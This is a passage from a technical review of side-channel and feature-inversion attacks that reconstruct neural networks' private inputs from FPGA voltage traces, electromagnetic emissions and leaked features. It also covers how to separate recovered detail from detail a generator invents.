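### Generators compared with formulas

With a generator, the attacker can skip much of the analysis that direct estimation requires. Power2Picture, for example, did not need a model of the measuring equipment like the one Wei and colleagues used. A trained model can also detect patterns that people miss. Horváth and colleagues could not distinguish the traces of different digits by inspection, but their model usually identified the right digit.

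Power2Picture's reconstructions of handwritten digits were recognisable more often than Wei and colleagues', but their pixels were less accurate. When Power2Picture's generator was trained on the original pictures, a classifier recognised 95.0% of 10,000 reconstructions, and the average pixel error was about 28 levels. For Wei and colleagues' lookup table, the figures were 89.8% and 1.65 levels. This is not a controlled comparison, because the boards and circuits differed and Wei and colleagues attacked the same device they had profiled. But the results fit how the methods work, since a generator trained on digits tends to draw clean strokes. A classifier recognises these easily even if their edges are slightly out of place, but each misplaced edge adds a large pixel error.

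Researchers also expect trained models to tolerate misaligned traces. A convolutional encoder applies the same filters at every point in a trace, so a small shift should have little effect, and earlier work on encryption supports this. Power2Picture's generator starts with fully connected layers, which give each moment in the trace its own weights, so a shift could matter more. In both FPGA attacks, a signal from the accelerator synchronised the recordings. A real attacker would have to use the drop in voltage to detect when the accelerator starts, and the experiments did not measure how much errors in that detection would degrade the reconstructions.

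Retraining can also defeat a defence that alters every picture in the same way. Etim and colleagues replaced each pixel value with a similar one that has a different number of 1s in binary, which changes the power trace. This reduced the victim network's accuracy more than the attacker's. At the strongest setting, all of the attacker's classifiers regained accuracy when trained on altered pictures. Etim and colleagues conclude that a robust defence needs random changes or changes that depend on the picture.

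### A matching device, network and set of pictures

Unlike a formula, a generator works only as well as its training conditions match the real attack. Power2Picture tested several mismatches between the two. The victim was LeNet, a small convolutional network, and its inputs were 28-by-28-pixel images of either handwritten digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing. Five sensors on the same chip as the network measured the voltage. In every row of the table except the last, the researchers trained the generator on one board and attacked another board of the same model.

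| Victim | Originals recognised | Reconstructions recognised | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, smaller FPGA, 25 °C | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.62 |
| Digits, smaller FPGA, 0 °C | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.59 |
| Digits, smaller FPGA, 70 °C | 98.7% | 94.2% | 0.57 |
| Digits, smaller FPGA, retrained network | 98.9% | 92.9% | 0.57 |
| Clothing, smaller FPGA | 88.0% | 65.0% | 0.38 |
| Digits, larger FPGA | 98.9% | 49.8% | 0.49 |
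| Digits, larger FPGA, same board | 98.9% | 67.2% | 0.60 |

Temperature had little effect on the attack, although the generator had trained only on traces from an ordinary office. The attack also worked after the network's weights changed, so an attacker who knows the architecture may not need an exact copy of the victim's network. Changing boards was a bigger problem on the larger FPGA, where it lowered results by 17 points. Even without a change of boards, results were worse on the larger FPGA than on the smaller one, which the researchers attribute to the larger FPGA's weaker voltage fluctuations.

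The scores in the table do not always agree. The last row has a higher SSIM than the test at 70 °C, yet the classifier recognised far fewer of its digits.

Reconstruction also works better when the private inputs resemble the training data. When Yuan and colleagues trained on a general collection of photographs rather than a single kind, they found the original among 100 candidates only 4.4% of the time. Talking Traces left five of the 35 words out of training and tested on all 35, repeating this seven times with different words. Average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with about 81% after training on every word. If accuracy on the other 30 words stayed at 81% and all the words were equally common, the classifier recognised about 35% of the unseen words. Guessing would give 2.9%, so the generator was not simply choosing among words it had memorised, but it did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

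### Parallel hardware and commercial chips

Horváth and colleagues warn that FPGAs and graphics processors do so much in parallel that an attacker often can't count a network's layers in a trace. A generator can reconstruct inputs without separating the layers. In Talking Traces, the accelerator processed several layers at once, and the end of the first layer was hard to see in the voltage, but the attack still recovered most of the words. Overlapping work adds other activity to each reading, though, so an attack that succeeds on a small network may fail on a large one.

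Profiling can fail altogether if the victim's network contains a secret type of layer, because the attacker cannot practice on it. Horváth and colleagues also found in 2024 that research on physical attacks had covered only fully connected, convolutional and binary networks, and not yet transformers or diffusion models.

Attacks that use sensors on the victim's chip face a further obstacle. Etim and colleagues note that Amazon's current FPGA service still does not let customers share a chip.

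Physical access removes this obstacle for devices outside data centres. Pankner and colleagues attacked Google's Coral Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks. They recorded its electromagnetic emissions, trained a generative network with a custom loss, and reconstructed images that several different network architectures had processed. This extends the method from circuits that researchers load onto an FPGA themselves to a commercial product. The study's abstract gives no datasets, image sizes, noise levels or similarity scores, so it is unclear from the abstract whether the attack works on detailed photographs or carries over from one Edge TPU to another.

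## How much of a reconstruction is recovered and how much is invented

A generator trained on faces would turn any trace into a sharp face, even a trace recorded while the chip was idle. A correct detail in the reconstruction is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the detail was recovered from the trace. Two eyes in a reconstructed face would be correct, for example, but the generator draws two eyes on every face.

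A detail in a reconstruction comes from the leak only if a different private image would have produced a different detail. Researchers can check this by changing only one part of an attack at a time. They can scramble the leaked signal, replace the generator, test on subjects absent from training, or generate several reconstructions from the same signal. They can also score the reconstruction before and after each processing step to see what each step added.

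### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans

A striking failure comes from outside computer security, in research that reconstructs what a person is looking at from a brain scan. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two methods that convert scans into features, from which a text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture. For each point in the brain, they shuffled the readings across the test scans, so that no scan was related to its picture. They then followed one method's published procedure, generating five images per scan and keeping the one most similar to the original picture, and the results still looked convincing.

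Keeping the best of five outputs requires comparing them with the original, which an attacker doesn't have. It also makes chance matches more common. If one output in five resembled the original by chance, the best of five would do so 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the time. Chance matches were also likely here because the pictures in the dataset fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and the same groups appeared in training and testing. On another dataset, whose test pictures showed subjects absent from training, the two methods produced realistic pictures of the wrong things, even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape.

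Shirakawa and colleagues traced part of the problem to the translation step. For a linear translator, the predicted features are a weighted sum of the training features:

prediction = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The terms y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training pictures, and only the weights m₁ to m_N depend on the scan. In the two-pixel example, suppose an attacker trains such a translator to output pixels, using only uniform pictures such as (0.3, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.8). Every weighted sum of these has two equal pixels, so the translator can never output an edge, even when the signal clearly records one. In simulations, a more varied training set reduced the problem. The equation doesn't apply to deep networks, but they can also learn to return only the kinds of picture they were trained on.

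When the researchers removed one group from training, such as skiing, the translated features often never pointed to that group. They still often beat chance on pairwise identification, a popular score that didn't reveal the failure because it measures only whether the prediction is closer to the true picture than to another randomly chosen one. A skier translated as a surfer would probably pass that test against a plate of food.

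They also gave the generators the true features of a picture, without using a brain scan. The text-guided methods drew the right subject, but the picture looked different from the original, while an older and simpler method came close to it. A generator that fails this test can't recover a picture from any measurement, however good. The test is easy to run on any attack that uses a generator, since it needs no measurements.

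Brain scans are far noisier than the features a device sends in split inference, so none of this is evidence against attacks such as DRAG on exact features. Power traces are a closer comparison.

### Colour photographs from a shared chip

Etim and colleagues reconstructed colour photographs from ImageNet using a voltage sensor on the same FPGA as the victim's circuit. Earlier attacks with such sensors, including Power2Picture, had recovered only small grey images. The attack works as follows:

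1. The victim's circuit slides one three-by-three filter over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 222 by 222 positions.
2. The sensor takes about 42 readings at each position.
3. The attacker aligns the readings with the positions and converts them to brightness.
4. Ordinary interpolation enlarges the result to the size of the original photograph.
5. If the recovered picture is grey, an existing colouring model adds the colour before or after the enlargement. An attacker who could measure each colour separately skips this step.

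The third step assumes that power follows brightness. Etim and colleagues call this idealised, because power mostly follows the number of 1s in a pixel's binary value. They present the pictures as a best case.

They first tested the sensor on artificial patterns, without a colouring model to fill in gaps. Pictures split into two halves and coarse checkerboards came out well. Finer checkerboards had clear errors, and smooth gradients turned into a few flat bands of grey. Such patterns are useful because nobody would mistake photographic detail invented by a generator for a recovered checkerboard.

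### What each step adds

The table gives scores averaged over five photographs, each compared with its full-size original. The first row shows how closely a photograph matches its original after being shrunk to 222 by 222 pixels and enlarged again, with no attack involved.

| Picture | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Original, shrunk and enlarged | 28.25 | 0.781 |
| Grey recovery, before colouring | 14.25 | 0.417 |
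| Grey recovery, after colouring | 14.21 | 0.417 |
| Colours measured separately | 14.77 | 0.426 |

Averaged over all six variants of the attack, SSIM was 0.420. Resizing alone lowers SSIM from 1 to 0.781, and the rest of the attack lowers it by another 0.361. The detail that resizing removes never reached the chip, because the network takes only 224 by 224 pixels. If a reconstruction shows finer detail than that, some model must have added it. The 0.781 is a practical ceiling, but a better way of enlarging images might exceed it by guessing some of the missing detail correctly.

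The learned colouring lowered average PSNR by 0.04 decibels and left average SSIM unchanged to three decimal places. The guessed colours raised PSNR by 0.88 decibels on one photograph and lowered it by 1.02 decibels on another.

These scores are a weak test of colour, though. Even measuring the colours separately, which recovers real colour information, gained only about half a decibel and 0.009 SSIM over the grey picture. The better reason to distrust the added colours is that the colouring model receives only the grey picture. It can colour grass green because grass is usually green, but it can't determine whether a car was red or blue unless the two colours differ in brightness.

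The accounting has an upper bound but no baseline. A blank mid-grey picture is never off by more than half the brightness range at any pixel, so it scores at least 6 decibels on every photograph and usually a good deal more. The attacks averaged 8.94 decibels on the fifth photograph. Without a blank picture's score on that photograph, it is hard to say whether the attacks did any better by this measure.

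### 50,000 pictures in software and nine on hardware

Etim and colleagues' other attack uses the more realistic assumption that power reveals the number of 1 bits in each pixel, from zero to eight. They try to name the photograph's subject rather than recover the photograph. To train classifiers, they convert ImageNet pictures into grids of these counts and multiply the counts by 31 to spread them over the usual brightness range. During an attack, the classifier receives the grid estimated from the voltage.

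This separates the question of whether perfect counts reveal the subject from the question of whether the sensor can obtain those counts. A single demonstration would mix the two. Testing the first requires no hardware, so they could use all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, but they had only nine pictures for the second.

| Classifier | Ordinary pictures | Exact counts, in software | Measured counts |
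|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 63.6% | 3 of 9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 68.2% | 4 of 9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.1% | 58.6% | 1 of 9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.7% | 59.3% | 2 of 9 |
| ConvNeXt | 84.1% | 74.2% | 2 of 9 |

Random guessing among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time, so exact counts reveal the subject very well. For ConvNeXt, replacing brightness with the number of 1s lowers accuracy by only about ten percentage points.

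The classifiers did much worse with the measured counts. ConvNeXt identified two of the nine pictures; at its software accuracy, it would have identified six or seven. Every classifier failed on all three low-contrast pictures, whose measured grids clearly didn't match the true ones. For each of the six high-contrast pictures, at least one classifier was right, but an attacker wouldn't know which one.

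Nine pictures are too few to support finer conclusions. Etim and colleagues observe that older networks seemed to do better on the measured grids. However, they tested the ViT at two stages of its training, with software accuracies less than a point apart, and there was no picture that both versions named correctly. The nine pictures also had either very high or very low contrast. Most ordinary photographs fall between those extremes, and the test doesn't show where in that range the attack starts to fail.

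The number is small because the data link was slow, taking about 33 minutes to transfer the readings for one picture. The sensor's buffer also held only half a picture, so the victim had to process exactly the same picture twice. Consecutive video frames would be only approximately the same, and Etim and colleagues did not measure the error this would cause.

Other conditions also favoured the attacker. The first layer ran in isolation, without the rest of the network or other customers' circuits drawing power, and the researchers amplified the signal. The victim's clock ran at 25 MHz and the sensor's at 50 MHz, so the sensor took two readings per cycle. Accelerators in data centres typically run at 100 to 300 MHz. At 200 MHz, the same sensor would get one reading every four cycles. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept, which seems right. The software result holds for any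 attacker who obtains the counts, but the hardware result shows only that the attack is possible for some pictures under these conditions.

### A defence that changed the wrong quantity

The defence they tried, replacing each pixel value with another from a fixed table, shows how misleading nine pictures can be. They applied it to the six high-contrast pictures, with a limit of 30 brightness levels. The seven trained models (five designs, two of them at two stages of training) named the subject in 16 of 42 attempts before the defence and in six afterwards.

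In a software test on 50,000 pictures, the same defence reduced the VGG-19 attacker's accuracy only from 63.6% to 60.6%, but reduced the accuracy of a victim using VGG-19 from 72.4% to 28.5%. The table was chosen by a rule that favours a large change in brightness for each change in the number of 1s. It shifted brightness by 29 levels on average and the number of 1s by exactly one. The victim's network depends on brightness and the attacker on the number of 1s, so a defender wants nearly the opposite.

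Both results may be correct. The table gives black pixels one 1 instead of none and white pixels seven 1s instead of eight, which narrows the range that a noisy sensor has to distinguish. The software test has no noise, so it can't show that benefit. But a defender could hardly rely on the attacker's sensor staying noisy. Attackers also regained between 1.8 and 11.1 points by retraining on altered pictures with a limit of 90 levels, where the defence hurt them most.

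For future work, Etim and colleagues suggest the opposite rule, swapping values such as 128 and 127, which look alike but differ greatly in their number of binary 1s. With a limit of 30, this would change brightness by 15.6 levels on average and the number of 1s by 3.5. An attacker could still retrain on the swapped values if the table of swaps stayed fixed.

### Replacing the generator

The colouring model was a separate step, so its contribution was easy to isolate. In DRAG, the generator and the leaked features shape the picture together, so there is no earlier picture made without the generator. Lei and colleagues instead replaced Stable Diffusion with a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms, and attacked the same everyday scenes, faces and objects. The table gives MS-SSIM for CLIP-ViT-B/16 and includes rMLE, the search that assumes only smoothness, for comparison.

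| Split after | DRAG, Stable Diffusion | DRAG, bedroom model | rMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Layer 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Layer 6 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Layer 9 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Layer 12 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Up to layer 3, whether the generator was trained on faces makes almost no difference. The features determine the picture, so a reader can trust the details. At layer 12, the bedroom model scores barely better than the smoothness penalty, so nearly all of DRAG's lead over rMLE depended on a suitable generator. LPIPS follows the same pattern, rising from 0.19 to 0.49 at layer 12 with the bedroom model, compared with 0.59 for rMLE.

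MS-SSIM compares the reconstruction with the private picture, so the extra 0.27 with Stable Diffusion reflects structure that was actually there. A suitable generator can supply correct structure in two ways. It can correctly fill in what usually surrounds a nose, or it can help the search reach a picture that the features determine but that a search limited to bedroom pictures never finds. Replacing the generator measures how much the attack depends on it but can't separate these two effects. The replacement also changed the whole model, so some of the loss may be due to differences in quality rather than in training pictures.

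An attacker or auditor who doesn't have the original can use the same test to judge which details were recovered. Details that stay the same under two very different generators probably come from the features, and the rest need other evidence.

Lei and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the generator and changing the private pictures to aerial photographs. DRAG and DRAG++ both still reconstructed them, even though DRAG++'s inverse network was trained on ImageNet. But Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from the web and may well have included aerial views, so the mismatch was probably milder than with bedrooms.

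### Scrambled signals and unfamiliar people

Running an attack on a scrambled signal shows how well it would score without the leak, a baseline that the FPGA study lacks. How informative this baseline is depends on the metric. In Hoefler and colleagues' face experiment, a random mask gave more than a third of the true mask's SSIM. They also compared faces using a recognition network's similarity score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The random mask scored 0.012 and the true mask 0.510, so almost all of the true mask's similarity score depended on the leak.

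The choice of scrambled signal also affects what the comparison can show. A random mask or a shuffled scan resembles nothing the generator saw in training, so outscoring it may show only that the attack recognised the general subject. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, proposes a stricter comparison within the same category. For a leak from a face-recognition system, this could mean giving the generator another person's signal. If the score hardly fell, the attack would have recovered little more than the fact that the picture showed a face.

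Zhang and colleagues combine such controls into a single number that is near zero when a reconstruction's score doesn't depend on the brain signal. They present it as a diagnostic that still needs validation. They also list ten items that a study should report. None of the ten published studies they examined reported every item in a form that a reader could fully check.

Scrambling the signal doesn't rule out memorisation, because the true signal may lead the generator to a stored picture. To rule it out, the face experiment left some people out of training, which lowered identification only slightly. The text-guided brain decoders failed the equivalent test with unfamiliar subjects. Both attacks produced recognisable pictures on familiar material, so appearance alone would not have predicted which one would pass.

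### Several draws from one signal

An attacker can also use a generator that returns a different picture each time. Perera and colleagues generate five pictures from the same features by changing only the initial random numbers. The features do not determine the details that differ among the five pictures.

Unit D from the two-pixel example shows that there is an edge but not which side is brighter, so an ideal generator picks the bright side at random. Two draws disagree half the time, which shows that the side was guessed. But five draws all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so an invented detail can still look recovered when only a few draws are compared.

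Agreement between reconstructions is harder to interpret than disagreement. If a generator only draws faces with two eyes, five reconstructions will all have two eyes even if the leaked activations contain no information. A generator that has learned too narrow a range of pictures will repeat many more details than that. FIA-Flow returns a single picture for given features, so rerunning it on the same features can't show which details were invented. An auditor therefore has to compare several reconstructions from the real activations with several from scrambled ones. If a detail appears in both sets, it came from the generator.

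A viewer could in principle also use the uncertainty map from Perera and colleagues' method to shade the doubtful parts of a reconstruction, in blocks of about eight by eight pixels. But the network learned to predict uncertainty from ImageNet photographs and could be badly overconfident on a hospital scan. The map also gives only a typical error, which describes a blurred edge better than a choice between two quite different faces. Perera and colleagues use the map to guide generation and judge it by the quality of the resulting pictures, which doesn't establish that it marks the details that are wrong.

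They also run each reconstruction through the victim's network and compare its features with the leaked ones. On ConvNeXt, the average distance was 0.208 for a plain decoder and 0.052 for their method. A large distance is good evidence that the reconstruction contains errors. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions of AlexNet's last layer showed that a reconstruction can be wrong even when the distance is small.

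### Scores that disagree with people

All the tests above need a score, and the usual scores are poor measures of privacy. In the FPGA study, the fifth of the five photographs had the lowest PSNR but the highest SSIM, so it leaked the least by PSNR and the most by SSIM.

Sun and colleagues compared such scores with human judgement. They attacked 14 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and ranked them by how often people could recognise the reconstructions, and again by each score. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of classifier pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

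| Judge | Kendall's τ with people | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.29 | 65% |
| LPIPS | 0.40 | 70% |
| FID | 0.56 | 78% |
| Classifier with 65% accuracy | 0.50 | 75% |
| Classifier with 82% accuracy | 0.70 | 85% |

A coin flip would get 50% of pairs right, so SSIM is a weak basis for saying that one network protects its users better than another. Running a good classifier on the reconstruction works better, as long as it covers the right categories.

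FID had the second-best result in this test even though it never compares a picture with its own original. The attack reconstructed pictures from gradients without a powerful image generator, so its failures tended to look like noise, and a realistic picture was usually a successful one. With a diffusion model, the failures look realistic too, so FID would probably lose most of its value as a measure of leakage, and could even give the best score to the attack that invents the most.

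People can also be fooled. Sun and colleagues asked annotators whether a reconstructed face and a photograph showed the same person, and included mismatched pairs. Without these, an annotator who saw two plausible faces might get into the habit of saying yes. The mismatched pairs are a control for human judgment, as a scrambled signal is for a reconstruction method. A study that shows readers only matching originals and reconstructions lacks this control.

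### When a category or a name is enough

This standard is arguably too high, since an attacker may not care whether the wallpaper is right. Etim and colleagues give the example of a hospital that runs a medical classifier on a shared chip. Learning that a scan belongs in the "malignant" class is a serious breach even if the attacker never sees the scan. An attacker who wants to publish an embarrassing picture may find guessed colours as useful as true ones.

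The objection is sound, but it leaves open how much of the attacker's answer is invented. If 90% of a clinic's scans are benign, an attacker who always answers "benign" is right 90% of the time without any leak. The leak has to be judged by how much it improves on that guess, which again means comparing the result with one from a scrambled signal.

Hoefler and colleagues point out that a reconstruction that identifies a person can fall under data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR. They recommend that companies base compliance on measured re-identification rather than pixel scores or the number of bits sent. By that standard, a reconstructed face with an invented background is still a leak of personal data if it can be used to identify the right person.

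Invented details can also harm people whose data never leaked. In the face experiment, the best match from masks alone was the right person about one time in four. That is a real loss of privacy, but an investigator who treated the match as an identification would usually accuse the wrong person. A better generator could make the mistaken face more convincing.
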